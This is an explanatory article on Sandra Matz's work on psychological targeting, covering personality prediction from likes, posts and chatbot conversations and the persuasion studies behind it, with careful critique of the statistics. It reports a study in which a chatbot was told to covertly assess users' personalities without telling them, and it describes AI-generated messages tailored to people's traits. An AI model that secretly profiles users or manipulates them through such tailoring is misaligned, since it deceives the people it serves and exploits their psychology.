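# Sandra Matz's talks, podcasts and media appearances on AI, data and persuasion

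## Who Sandra Matz is and where she has made her case

Sandra Matz is a professor at Columbia Business School in New York and a computational social scientist, which means she uses large sets of data to study human behavior. She focuses on how people's psychology relates to the traces they leave when they use technology. Harvard Business Review Press published her book *Mindmasters: The Data-Driven Science of Predicting and Changing Human Behavior* in January 2025, and around that time she presented its argument on radio programs and podcasts, to business audiences and in magazines.

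Matz earned her first degree, in psychology, at Freiburg in Germany. She completed her doctorate at the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre in July 2017, according to the research group's profile, *Dr Sandra Matz*. She joined Columbia the same year and is now its Lulu Chow Wang Professor of Business, according to Columbia Business School's *Sandra Matz*.

In *Psychological Targeting*, an essay for the school's website, Matz (2023) traced her interest to 2011, when she met two Cambridge postgraduates, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They had built a Facebook app called myPersonality, and in less than five years more than 7 million people had used it to take a personality test. Kosinski and Stillwell then invited users to share their Facebook profiles for research, so they could compare people's online behavior with their test scores. Matz compares this with a 1951 study in which two psychologists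 had eight assistants follow a seven-year-old boy for 14 hours and write down what he did, minute by minute. Phones, bank cards and cameras now keep a similar record of almost everyone.

### Psychological targeting and its vocabulary

Columbia credits Matz with coining the term "psychological targeting". Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2019), in *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting*, defined it as predicting people's psychological profiles from their digital footprints to influence their attitudes, emotions or behavior. A digital footprint is the record a person leaves through posts, searches, purchases, phone sensors and the like. In *The psychology of data*, a Rotman Visiting Experts podcast from the University of Toronto's business school, Matz said that algorithms first translate these footprints into psychological insights, and someone can then use those insights to change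 what a person does.

*Mindmasters with Sandra Matz*, a podcast from BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, quotes her describing it more dramatically as "the ability of algorithms to penetrate our minds". The 2019 wording is the better guide because it describes something people do for a purpose. A researcher who infers depression from phone data and then leaves the person alone has not targeted anyone. Neither has a shop that recommends a second novel to someone who bought the first, because it predicts future purchases from past ones without considering the buyer's psychology. Matz thinks it is worth inferring psychological traits because people can understand them. She told the Rotman audience that people would describe a cousin as extroverted, not as a list of card payments.

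The traits she uses most are the Big Five, the standard set in personality research. Openness is curiosity and a taste for the new, and conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline. Extraversion is sociability. Agreeableness is concern for others and for getting along, and people who score low on it tend to be competitive and critical. Neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and distress. Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements such as "I make a mess of things" describe them. The scores describe tendencies, and people can act differently depending on the situation. On the investors' podcast Top Traders Unplugged (2025), Matz called herself an introvert who can "step it up" in front of a class of MBA students.

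Matz also divides the traces people leave into identity claims and behavioral residue. In Hidden Brain's *What Your Online Self Reveals About You*, she credited the distinction to the psychologist Sam Gosling, who studied how well strangers could judge people from their bedrooms and offices. An identity claim is something people display to tell others who they are, such as a poster on the wall. Behavioral residue is a trace they leave unintentionally, such as an unmade bed. Online, a public post is an identity claim and a phone's location record is behavioral residue.

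A single post can contain both an identity claim and behavioral residue. People who post a photograph of an expensive vacation are showing that they can afford it. Matz and her colleagues also found that poorer Facebook users write more about themselves and about the present, which few of them would intend as a signal of income. The Hidden Brain host, Shankar Vedantam, introduced a study of Facebook likes as an example of behavioral residue, but Matz told the Rotman audience that likes are "very explicit identity claims". She is right by her own definition, so one of the studies she cites most often concerns traces that people leave on purpose.

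Residue matters to her because it answers a common objection, that social media shows only a polished self. She says people can pretend to be organized on Facebook for a few weeks, but can hardly keep it up across every source of data for months. Guy Kawasaki got an everyday example from her in *Sandra Matz*, an episode of his podcast Remarkable People. Matz said she might not admit to being disorganized on a job applicant's questionnaire. Her data would still show it, since her phone keeps running out of battery and she goes to the corner deli five times a day because she cannot plan the next meal.

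### Cambridge Analytica and the years before ChatGPT

People often connect Matz with Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm at the center of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data. In her 2023 essay she wrote that the firm had "allegedly" built psychological profiles of millions of users without their knowledge and sent them political advertisements that played on their fears. She told Kawasaki that she gets mixed up with the firm "all the time" and is not surprised, because she earned her doctorate in Cambridge on the same topic. She also acknowledged that the idea of predicting a person's psychology from a social media profile began at the university, and said "that's where it was taken from".

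She denies any part in the firm's work. She says that she and her colleagues helped the journalists who broke the story, first in Switzerland, by explaining how someone could obtain such data and turn them into profiles. She calls this a point of pride and says it made her think hard about ethics. She also writes in her essay that the affair made the danger of psychological targeting "abundantly clear". The allegations do suggest that a political firm was willing to try it, but she offers no evidence in the essay on whether the advertisements changed any votes.

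The Cambridge Analytica scandal gave her a larger audience for views she already held. In November 2019, she and her coauthors wrote in LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, that they had spoken publicly about both the opportunities and the risks, but that it took the scandal for people "to finally listen". They wanted privacy settings that protect users by default, and they saw "vast potential" for good, for instance in getting personalized support to people with depression. Matz (2019) had presented the favorable side to readers of a mobile marketing magazine that August, in *Psychological targeting*.

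In a July 2019 video, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Sandra Matz*, Matz was bolder about prediction than she later became. She reasoned that everything people know about themselves shows up in their behavior to some extent, so it is "very unlikely that there is something we really absolutely cannot predict". That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a trait can leave some mark on behavior and still be very hard to predict from it in any one person. On Hidden Brain five years later, she volunteered that the models do well on average but still make mistakes about individuals.

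Generative AI has made it easier to predict personality from digital traces, but it has changed Matz's argument less. When she began, she told Kawasaki, researchers had to collect digital traces and questionnaire scores from the same people and train a model on them. Now anyone can give ChatGPT a person's posts or searches and ask for a Big Five profile, although nobody trained it for that task. She now also worries that generative AI systems, which are built to give the most likely answer, will make the people who rely on them boring.

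### The appearances

Matz has spoken to general listeners mostly through long interviews. The Hidden Brain episode of December 16, 2024 presented her work as a way to understand oneself, and much of the conversation was about helpful uses, such as saving money, spotting depression early and keeping students from dropping out. Kawasaki's episode, which Columbia Business School lists under February 12, 2025, was darker. Its subtitle is "The Personal Data Privacy Crisis", and he pressed her on whether the Nazis could have found Jews through today's technology companies. She thought it would be "incredibly easy".

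On May 30, 2025, Matz was a guest on TED Radio Hour, in NPR's *How AI is using your data to influence you* (2025). This was a radio interview, not a talk on a TED stage. In *A data scientist on how AI is being used to profile you*, Zomorodi, Delahoussaye and Meshkinpour (2025) promised to explain how AI-driven targeting can influence listeners' choices and to offer advice on staying safer online.

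Matz talked more about how to use the science when she spoke to business audiences. At Rotman, she described advertisements for a beauty retailer written separately for extroverts and introverts, then warned that customers who discover such tailoring may feel manipulated even when the company means well. Her BCG conversation with the institute's chairman, Martin Reeves, also covered regulation and new business models. On Top Traders Unplugged, she spoke to investors at greater length about consent, cookies and how personalization narrows people's choices. In The WIE Suite's *Professor Sandra Matz Explores the Intersection of Psychology, Data Science, and Technology* (2025), a masterclass for business leaders on April 10, she recommended generative AI as "an extremely good intern" for writing advertisements and sketching customer types, and told companies to keep their confidential data out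 of it.

In *What Psychological Targeting Can Do*, published in Harvard Business Review, Matz (2023) argued that the practice is a useful marketing tool, not brainwashing, and urged companies to obtain consent and collect little data. On January 22, 2025, the technology site Built In ran her op-ed *The Case for Privacy by Design*, about a future in which people opt in to sharing their data instead of having to opt out. The interview in Columbia Magazine's *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You* is the plainest short introduction to her terms. In it, she admits that when she has a crying baby and something to look up, she clicks "accept all" like everyone else.

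Matz kept making her case in public after the book's first year. *Privacy isn't dead, it's just that tech companies have made it inconvenient* (Matz, 2026) challenges the reasons people give for not protecting their data. She wrote it for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and the regional newspaper site TribLive also carried it.

### The village

Many of these appearances open with the same story. Matz grew up in the far southwest of Germany, in a village of 500 people with two restaurants, one church and no shops. At 15, as she told it on Hidden Brain, she talked her boyfriend into letting her ride his motorcycle on an abandoned airfield, and crashed it. Everybody knew as soon as the bike reached the repair shop. Neighbors brought it up for weeks, some to scold her and some to tell her about their own childhood offenses.

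Those neighbors could also be a great help. When she hesitated over taking a year off before university, they told her she had always longed to leave the village and see the world, and helped her find a job to pay for it. On the management podcast Coaching for Leaders (2025), she also described the downside, saying it felt as though someone was "pulling the strings behind my back".

Matz compares the use of personal data to the way her neighbors behaved. First they noticed things like the bumper sticker on her car and how often she ran for the bus. From these details they worked out what she hoped for and feared, and then they used what they knew to advise her or to meddle in whom she dated. *The Nosy Neighbor is Your Web Browser*, Matz's own short version of the book, describes a digital counterpart of her sixty-year-old neighbor Klaus, who reads her Facebook messages, collects her card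 purchases and follows her phone. Algorithms turn this record into a psychological profile, which companies use to suggest what she should buy or hear. The profile can help or harm her, because good advice and manipulation both depend on knowing a person well.

Matz had been doing the research for some years before she thought of the story. Home for Christmas, she was trying to explain to a friend why her work both excited and troubled her, and the two of them saw the likeness to their childhood. So the story is a way of explaining the research rather than its origin.

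The analogy describes the mechanism well but the relationship much less well. Matz knew who her 499 neighbors were and could watch them in return, and those who answered her crash with stories of their own revealed something about themselves. A neighbor who spread a cruel rumor had to keep living down the road from her family. Few people could name the companies that hold their location history, let alone put social pressure on one. The motives differ too. The neighbors who urged her to travel had little to gain, whereas the life insurer in her own example looks for anxious customers to sell them the most expensive policy.

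Companies are more answerable than Klaus in one respect, since nobody could have made him forget about the motorcycle. As Matz told Kawasaki, European law lets people request their data and have them deleted, and California's law comes close.

Matz said of the village analogy on Top Traders Unplugged, "It's not exactly the same," and that much of her thinking since has been about the differences and about risks the village may not have posed. She describes several of these elsewhere, though seldom as corrections to the analogy. Algorithms can learn from millions of people at once, which no neighbor could. A person who loses a job or a loan because of an algorithm's guess about their character may never see that guess. And data can remain after the people who promised to look after them have left, so a company's next chief executive or a country's next government can use old records in new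 ways.

Dave Stachowiak, the host of Coaching for Leaders, read out a line from Matz's book in which she says that once she understood the village game, she "learned to play it to my advantage". Her largest concession is that she does not expect people to manage the same with their data. In her short version of the book, she writes that finding one's way through the digital village alone is "a nearly impossible task" and that anyone who wants to win there has to change the rules.

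## The claim that algorithms know people better than their friends do

One of Matz's most frequent claims is that a computer can judge people's personality from the Facebook pages they like better than most people who know them can. On Hidden Brain she said the algorithm was more accurate than coworkers, friends and family members, and "slightly inferior" to a spouse or partner. She said much the same on Rotman Visiting Experts. Both times she added that with more kinds of data and newer methods, a computer could probably be more accurate than a spouse too.

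"Know" has a narrow meaning here. When the host of Top Traders Unplugged asked her about it, Matz explained that it means how closely an algorithm can reproduce a person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. The algorithm can predict how someone would describe themselves on the Big Five traits, but it may have no information about their father's illness or why they left their last job. By this measure, a friend who correctly sees that someone is less organized than they believe counts as less accurate.

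Matz is aware of the problem. She said that other people may have "a much better read" on a person, and that researchers can compare the descriptions by testing how well each predicts something else, such as life satisfaction or whether someone works in sales. She says computer predictions can predict such outcomes as well as people's own answers do, and that combining the two works better still. This is a stronger argument for the algorithm than the comparison with spouses, because it does not depend on the questionnaire being correct.

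### How a model predicts a trait

Researchers collect Facebook likes and personality questionnaire scores from thousands of people. A model then estimates how people who like a page differ on average from people who don't. In Matz's example, followers of Lady Gaga's page might be a little more extroverted than average, and followers of CNN's page a little more conscientious and open-minded. The model gives each page a weight for each trait. To estimate a new person's traits, it adds up the weights of the pages that person likes. One page is weak evidence, since plenty of introverts like Lady Gaga, but a few hundred can be informative. Researchers then test the model on people whose answers they didn't use to train it.

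The same method works with other kinds of data. Matz told the Rotman audience that many clues are simple: extroverts write more about social activities, spend more in bars and move around more. In the study she described on Hidden Brain, she and her colleagues used Facebook posts to predict how much people earn. Some clues were obvious, such as talk of luxury brands. Poorer users also focused more on themselves and the present, which Matz thinks is because it is hard to think about anything else when money for food is short. That explanation is plausible, but the model would predict just as well if she were wrong.

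Matz also says that phones can show when people depart from their usual selves. On Top Traders Unplugged, she gave the example of an extrovert at home with only the television on and no other phones nearby. An algorithm could lower its estimate of how extroverted he feels at that moment. The host had just told her about happily spending the previous Sunday alone in a dark room, watching tennis for six hours. A phone could detect the quiet room, but it would be much harder to tell from that whether he was enjoying himself or longing for company.

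Matz is more hesitant about predicting personality from faces. When Michal Kosinski first published research on predicting personal traits from photographs, she thought it sounded like pseudoscience. She now says she is "still skeptical" but would not rule it out. Some of the signal comes from grooming and from how people take pictures. Extroverted women, for instance, tend to photograph themselves from above, while introverts more often show their nostrils and wear glasses. The dispute is over whether facial features alone carry any information. Matz thinks they conceivably could, because attractive children may become more outgoing when people smile at them, and because hormones such as testosterone affect both faces and behavior. She thinks the question is harder to settle for sexual orientation, because researchers cannot fully separate features from grooming.

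### The Facebook likes study

The comparison with friends and spouses comes from *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). Matz did not co-write the paper and credits it to her former colleagues at Cambridge. The researchers used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire through the myPersonality app. They produced the computer's judgments by fitting a form of linear regression to the volunteers' Facebook likes. For the human judgments, they asked Facebook friends to fill in a ten-item questionnaire about the volunteers.

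The researchers measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the computer's judgments and 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

The study became famous for the figures the University of Cambridge gave when announcing it. The computer needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 likes at the time. The researchers took the accuracy of colleagues, relatives and spouses from an earlier analysis of many studies, so they did not test the computer against the volunteers' own spouses.

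Listeners heard figures close to these. The Hidden Brain host gave the thresholds as 10, 65 and 120 likes, but 65 is slightly too low for friends and 120 is clearly too low for family. Matz's description of the computer as "slightly inferior" to a spouse fits a user with the average 227 likes, for whom the computer scored 0.56 and a spouse 0.58. The Top Traders host cited her book for the claim that "a few hundred likes" are enough to beat a spouse, which fits a user with 300. The two statements are compatible because they describe different amounts of data.

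The comparison favored the computer in one respect. The researchers had trained it on the questionnaire answers of thousands of other people, so it could learn how people with certain likes tend to describe themselves. The friends had only their own impressions, which they gave by answering ten questions. The computer's result was also high for this kind of model. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that in an earlier study of more than 58,000 Facebook users, Kosinski and his colleagues predicted the Big Five from likes with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43.

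Youyou and colleagues also ran the kind of test Matz recommends and found that the computer's judgments predicted outcomes such as substance use, physical health and political attitudes better than the friends' judgments did. The results for health and substance use are more impressive than those for political attitudes, which are fairly easy to predict because people can like a politician's page and a score built from likes may reflect that.

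### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.56 leaves a lot of room for error about any one person, even though it sounds high. Its square, about 31%, is the share of the variation that predictions and questionnaire answers have in common. An easier measure to understand may be how often the prediction puts someone in the correct half of the population, such as the more extroverted half.

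Suppose that predicted scores P and actual scores A both follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and the same spread. The actual score is then A = rP + √(1 − r²)E, where r is the correlation and E is everything the prediction misses. On a graph with P and E as its axes, people are scattered equally in all directions around the center. One line through the center separates those with high predictions from those with low ones, and another separates high from low actual scores. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the people whom the model puts in the wrong half lie in the two wedges between them. They make up arccos(r)/π of the population, so the chance of a correct placement is

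1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A coin toss puts 50% of people on the correct side of the middle. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 60%, the friends' 0.49 to 66%, and the computer's 0.56 to 69%. "Better than your friends" therefore means that the computer places about three more people in every hundred correctly.

Predictions are more reliable at the extremes. If an advertiser picks only the tenth of users whom the model rates as most extroverted, about 87% of them will actually be in the more extroverted half, assuming the same bell curves and a correlation of 0.56. This helps explain how a company can profit from a model that misjudges nearly a third of people, since it can ignore the doubtful cases and absorb the cost of its mistakes. An employer or lender who has to decide about every applicant cannot ignore the doubtful cases, and their mistakes harm the people who are wrongly refused jobs or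 loans.

Matz also cites much weaker correlations in her interviews. She often tells a story about a conference where the psychologist James Pennebaker asked a room of colleagues what frequent use of "I," "me" and "myself" reveals. Her table guessed narcissism, but the answer was emotional distress. She told Kawasaki that this makes sense because people who feel low keep asking themselves why they feel bad and whether they will get better.

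Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, found a real but small correlation of 0.13. At that strength, counting pronouns would correctly place someone in the more or less depressed half of people about 54% of the time. Even among the tenth of people who use "I" the most, only about 59% would be in the more depressed half. Matz's own income study found that poorer people also write more about themselves, so a post full of "I" could come from someone who is depressed, short of money, or just telling a story.

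Kawasaki asked whether a drug company could sell anti-anxiety pills to people who say "I" a lot. Matz answered that "it is that simple," though she would not pitch it to the companies herself, and then warned that there is "a lot of error at the individual level." The warning should carry more weight than the first answer. A company might do slightly better than random advertising, but it would also reach many people who don't need the pills. When Kawasaki worried that his listeners would start counting their pronouns, she told them that frequent use only raises the likelihood.

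Some of her other examples are about places rather than people. She and her colleagues found that areas where people expressed more negative emotion on social media were more likely to vote for Brexit or for populist candidates. This pattern can help forecast an election, but it does not show how any individual voted, or even that the unhappy people in those areas were the ones who voted that way.

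A company may be able to tell exactly whose records it holds and still have only a rough idea of that person's character. Matz described MIT research on how easily someone can be identified from card or location records without names. Very few people buy a matcha latte at the same Starbucks at 7:20 a.m., eat lunch in the same place and take the same taxi downtown at night.

### Profiling without a specially trained model

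Matz told Kawasaki that generative AI has "democratized the entire process" of profiling, because ChatGPT needs no special training for it. She called the results "remarkable."

She helped produce the early evidence. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 adults in the myPersonality data, in batches of 20. A few plain sentences asked the models to score each personality trait from 1 to 5. The scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own answers, enough to put about 59% of people in the correct half for a given trait. ChatGPT was somewhat less accurate than models trained for the task on the same kind of text, which had averaged 0.37, but it needed no task-specific training data and almost no skill to use, which is what "democratized"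 implies. It also came close to its best accuracy with far fewer than 200 posts.

Both models rated users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. Correlations do not reveal this skew, because they depend on whether the model ranks people in the right order, but it matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for a profile of one person. The models also overrated women's agreeableness compared with men's.

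Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of the users. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, compared with 0.49 in the likes study, and Peters and Matz concluded that the AI was about as accurate as human observers. The sample is small, but the gap between the two correlations suggests that whether an algorithm knows people better than their friends do depends a good deal on which friends researchers ask and how.

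Findings from more recent studies differ on how well off-the-shelf models judge personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score people's personalities from video diaries and from recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds. "Zero-shot" means the models received no training for the task. The models' scores matched people's own answers as well as or better than several established benchmarks did, including judgments by others and specially built models. Averaging all seven models' scores worked best, and the scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health.

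The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* presented this as AI understanding people perhaps better than close friends and family do. According to the same article, however, the study did not test AI against friends or family. The benchmark came from other research, as it did for the spouses in 2015. The study also had only a little over 160 participants across its two samples. With 160 people, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one from about 0.26 to 0.52, so a small difference in accuracy between AI and human judges would be hard to detect.

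*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports contrary evidence. In a large sample of written answers to assessment questions, language models without task-specific training gave the worst results, and accuracy rose as researchers customized the models more. On this evidence, Matz is right that anyone can now produce a personality profile. It is still unclear whether that profile is as good as one from a specialist's model, and the answer may depend on the kind of text.

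### Search questions and chatbot conversations

Matz calls Google searches an "intimate window," because people type in questions they would not ask a friend or a spouse. She told Kawasaki about a documentary team that reconstructed a woman's life from her searches, including her anxiety at work, a pregnancy and a miscarriage. The team filmed the reconstruction with an actress and showed it to the woman, who realized how closely it matched her life. The example is powerful, but it involves little psychological prediction, because someone who searches for help after a miscarriage has more or less stated what happened.

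Kawasaki asked whether ChatGPT prompts reveal people in the same way, and Matz thought so. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) had already tested part of the idea. The researchers had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, without telling them what the study was for. GPT-4 then scored each person's traits from the transcript, and the researchers compared its scores with those from a questionnaire.

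The result depended heavily on how the chatbot behaved. When it was told only to be a helpful assistant, the average correlation was 0.12, about as weak as the link between using the word "I" and depression. When the researchers told it to get to know the user, the correlation rose to 0.22. It reached 0.44 when they told it to work out the user's Big Five traits and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them." A correlation of 0.44 is enough to correctly place about 65% of people above or below the median. Participants found this chatbot as natural and pleasant as the one told to get to know them, and liked both better than the plain assistant. The same model scored all the transcripts, so the gain came from what people revealed when the chatbot asked. An ordinary request for help reveals little about personality, but a company that wanted to learn more could have its chatbot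 ask, and users might not notice.

Fifteen messages in an experiment don't represent months of real use well. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 actual ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to sort users into three groups on each trait, and it beat chance in several cases but not all. The clearest example was extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If guessing were right a third of the time, the model would be right 48% of the time.

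Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported a top accuracy of 61% for the same study. The model had to choose among three groups, so this is better than it sounds and is not comparable with the 69% for Facebook likes, where the choice was between two halves. The model did worst on conscientiousness. Because the researchers trained it for the task, the study supports Matz's claim that data offer a window into personality more than her claim that anyone can now look through it.

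These tests also understate what a chat log can reveal, because they measure only the Big Five. A person who tells a chatbot about a diagnosis or a failing marriage has disclosed it, even if a model guesses their conscientiousness poorly. Longer chat histories also contain more information, and Desmarais reported that the model was most accurate for users who had them.

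## The claim that knowing people makes them easier to persuade

Matz cares about reading personality from data because of what someone can do with the result. She argues that data reveal what people want and fear, and that messages that fit those motives work better than those that don't, so whoever holds the data gains power over what people do. She adds that generative AI makes it practical to write such messages for everyone.

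She says of the second step that "the more you understand about someone, the more power you have over their behavior." Children, she told Kawasaki, know to ask their mother and father for the same candy in different ways. Marketers do this for millions of people when they work out what a camera means to a particular buyer, or whether someone worries about climate change because of their children or their property.

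The example makes the idea easy to accept, but the child has advantages that an advertiser lacks. Children have studied their parents for years, can watch their faces and can try again after a refusal. An advertiser usually has a rough guess about one or two of a person's traits and a few seconds of their attention.

### Moral reframing

Her political example is moral reframing, or arguing for a position from the listener's moral values instead of the speaker's own. The research, which Matz credits to others, uses a framework of five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals typically put most weight on care and fairness, while appeals to the other three are more likely to convince conservatives. A liberal who defends immigration as a matter of fairness may therefore fail to persuade a conservative. Kawasaki suggested telling a Republican that immigrants on H-1B skilled-worker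 visas have founded large companies that create jobs.

Matz thinks this is often easier for algorithms than for people, because algorithms have no ideology of their own. That may help with the wording, but the campaign that instructs the algorithm still has an ideology and a goal.

She also likes a finding that Republicans take climate change more seriously, and Democrats less seriously, when they hear that solving it means lower taxes and less government. This goes further than moral reframing because the two audiences hear about different policies, not just different reasons for the same policy.

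### Manipulation or taking another's point of view

Matz told Kawasaki that this kind of tailoring can look like manipulation, an attempt to convince people of something they "might not otherwise believe", or like a real effort to see the world as they do. Her description of manipulation is too broad, since it would cover any teacher who changes a student's mind. Better tests are whether the persuader is open about the tailoring, whether the message is true, and whose goal it serves.

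Telling people that a message is targeted at their personality matters because it lets them object, but it may not make the message less persuasive. When Matz and her coauthors told people that an AI had written advertisements for particular personalities, the advertisements worked about as well as they did without the disclosure. Another research team tested a pop-up that appeared when a political message fitted the user's personality suspiciously well, and reported the result in the title of their paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

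Requiring persuasion to be truthful rules out some cases. A politician who promises lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to another is deceiving at least one of them if the politician cannot keep both promises. Kawasaki's H-1B argument meets this requirement if the claim about jobs is correct, because the politician could repeat it to any audience.

A message can be open and true and still exploit someone. Matz and her coauthors gave the example of casino advertisements aimed at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. They contrasted this with directing people who show early signs of depression to professional advice. The two differ in whether the message helps people do something they would want on reflection, so whose goal it serves matters most.

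Matz's kinder description also depends on someone understanding the people being persuaded. A liberal who works out why a conservative values loyalty might change their own mind, but a campaign that asks ChatGPT for a "loyalty version" of its speech can send it without anyone on the staff learning anything about conservatives.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers can test a tailored message against a mismatched one, such as an advertisement for introverts shown to extroverts. They can also test it against a generic message or against the best single message they could send to everyone.

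These comparisons can produce very different results. A tailored message may beat a mismatched one only because the mismatch puts people off, or beat a generic one only because the generic one is dull. An advertiser who wants to know what personal data are worth needs to compare the tailored message with the best single message, because anyone can send that without knowing anything about the recipients.

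### The Facebook experiments of 2017

Matz's best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in. They used the myPersonality data to pick pages whose followers scored especially high or low on a trait. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" stood for introversion, and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion.

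The largest campaign sold beauty products to women in the UK and ran for seven days. Introverted and extroverted audiences each saw advertisements that either matched or mismatched their personality. Matched advertisements reached 1,576,505 people and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ones reached 1,553,488 people and led to 152. People who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy, which is the source of the claim of "up to 50% more purchases". Matching gained the retailer about one extra sale for every 19,000 people reached.

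Such a small difference can still save money. The retailer spent about £8 on advertising per sale with matched advertisements and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. But an effect this small gives an advertiser little power over any one person's behavior. The matched advertisements also attracted no more clicks than the mismatched ones, which is odd if they were more appealing.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched advertisements to openness. People who saw a matched advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The published counts for the two campaigns give these rates for each audience:

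| Audience and outcome | Matched ads, per 100,000 people | Mismatched ads, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty purchases | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extroverts, beauty purchases | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, app installs | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, app installs | 478 | 537 |

Based on these figures, the beauty retailer would have made roughly 13.6 sales per 100,000 people if it had shown everyone the advertisements for introverts, the best single message, compared with 15.1 with matching. That reduces the advantage of tailoring from 54% to 11%. The remaining advantage comes entirely from the extroverts, and a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about one time in ten if both kinds of advertisement worked equally well on them. For the crossword app, the advertisements for people low in openness did at least as well as the others with both audiences, so the company didn't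 need to know anyone's personality.

Only the third campaign included a company's standard advertisement. It promoted a puzzle game to people who already liked similar games, a group that turned out to be introverted on average. The standard text advertised "intense action", while the new text included the line "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. The new text produced 784 installs among 209,480 people and the old one 1,053 among 324,770, a relative increase of 15% in the install rate. Everyone in the tailored group saw the same text, so it may just have been a better advertisement. The researchers say a further analysis suggests this was not the whole explanation.

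In an article for Columbia Business School, they told general readers that the technology would "only become more common and more effective with time." Other researchers doubted that the experiments had shown it to be effective.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the advertisements to people at random. Its system looks for the users most likely to respond to each advertisement, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this "divergent delivery". So a difference in sales may come from who saw each advertisement rather than from its content.

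In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her coauthors agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but called them "highly unlikely" to explain these results. They have a point, because a system that was simply good at finding buyers would have raised sales for matched and mismatched advertisements alike. To create the pattern in the beauty campaign, it would have had to find better buyers for the matched advertisements than for the mismatched ones. That is less plausible but possible, because the system is designed to find the right people for each advertisement. The crossword campaign reached its groups unevenly, with between 8,926 and 29,277 people in each.

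Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refuted psychological targeting rather than supporting it. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) "respectfully" disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al* and called the effects robust.

### Messages written by ChatGPT

In 2017, people still had to write every version of an advertisement. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 could write them instead. They argued that a company could then automate the whole process, from profile to message, "at nearly no cost" beyond building and maintaining the system. Their four studies, made up of seven smaller ones, had 1,788 participants in all.

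The instructions were short, such as to write an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first experiments, participants saw two advertisements written for opposite personalities and marked on a scale which they found more persuasive. Extroverts tended to find the extroverted one more persuasive, with a standardized effect (read roughly like a correlation) of 0.40 among 120 people and 0.29 among 471. Matching iPhone advertisements to people's openness or conscientiousness also worked, but matching them to agreeableness did not.

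Results varied more with other topics. Three of the five moral values predicted which climate speech people preferred, while messages about exercise showed no clear effect. Across all the studies, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

The researchers measured how people rated the messages and how much they said they would pay, but nobody bought anything in these experiments. Effects on the amounts were weaker than effects on the ratings. When each participant saw only one version of a message, the matched version got better ratings but did not significantly change how much people said they would spend or donate.

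Most of these tests compared people's reactions to messages aimed at different personalities or values. Only the last study, with 297 people, compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. Each participant rated an advertisement that ChatGPT wrote based on their most unusual trait and another produced from a plain request. The personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome scored 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. This is a standardized difference of 0.16, so about 56% of people would prefer the personalized version if such differences follow a bell curve. For Nike sneakers, the difference was half as large and not statistically significant. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of their overall results comes from matched messages working better and how much from mismatched ones working worse.

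The participants had also filled in personality questionnaires, so the AI was working from their own answers. A company would usually have to guess. Suppose a trait has a correlation of β with people's preference between two advertisements, and the company's guess has a correlation of r with the trait. If the guess says nothing else about the preference, its correlation with the preference is

r × β.

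Multiplying 0.29 for extraversion by 0.29 for ChatGPT's accuracy from Facebook posts gives about 0.08. The company would correctly guess which advertisement a person leans toward about 53% of the time, compared with 59% if it had their questionnaire answers.

### What later studies found

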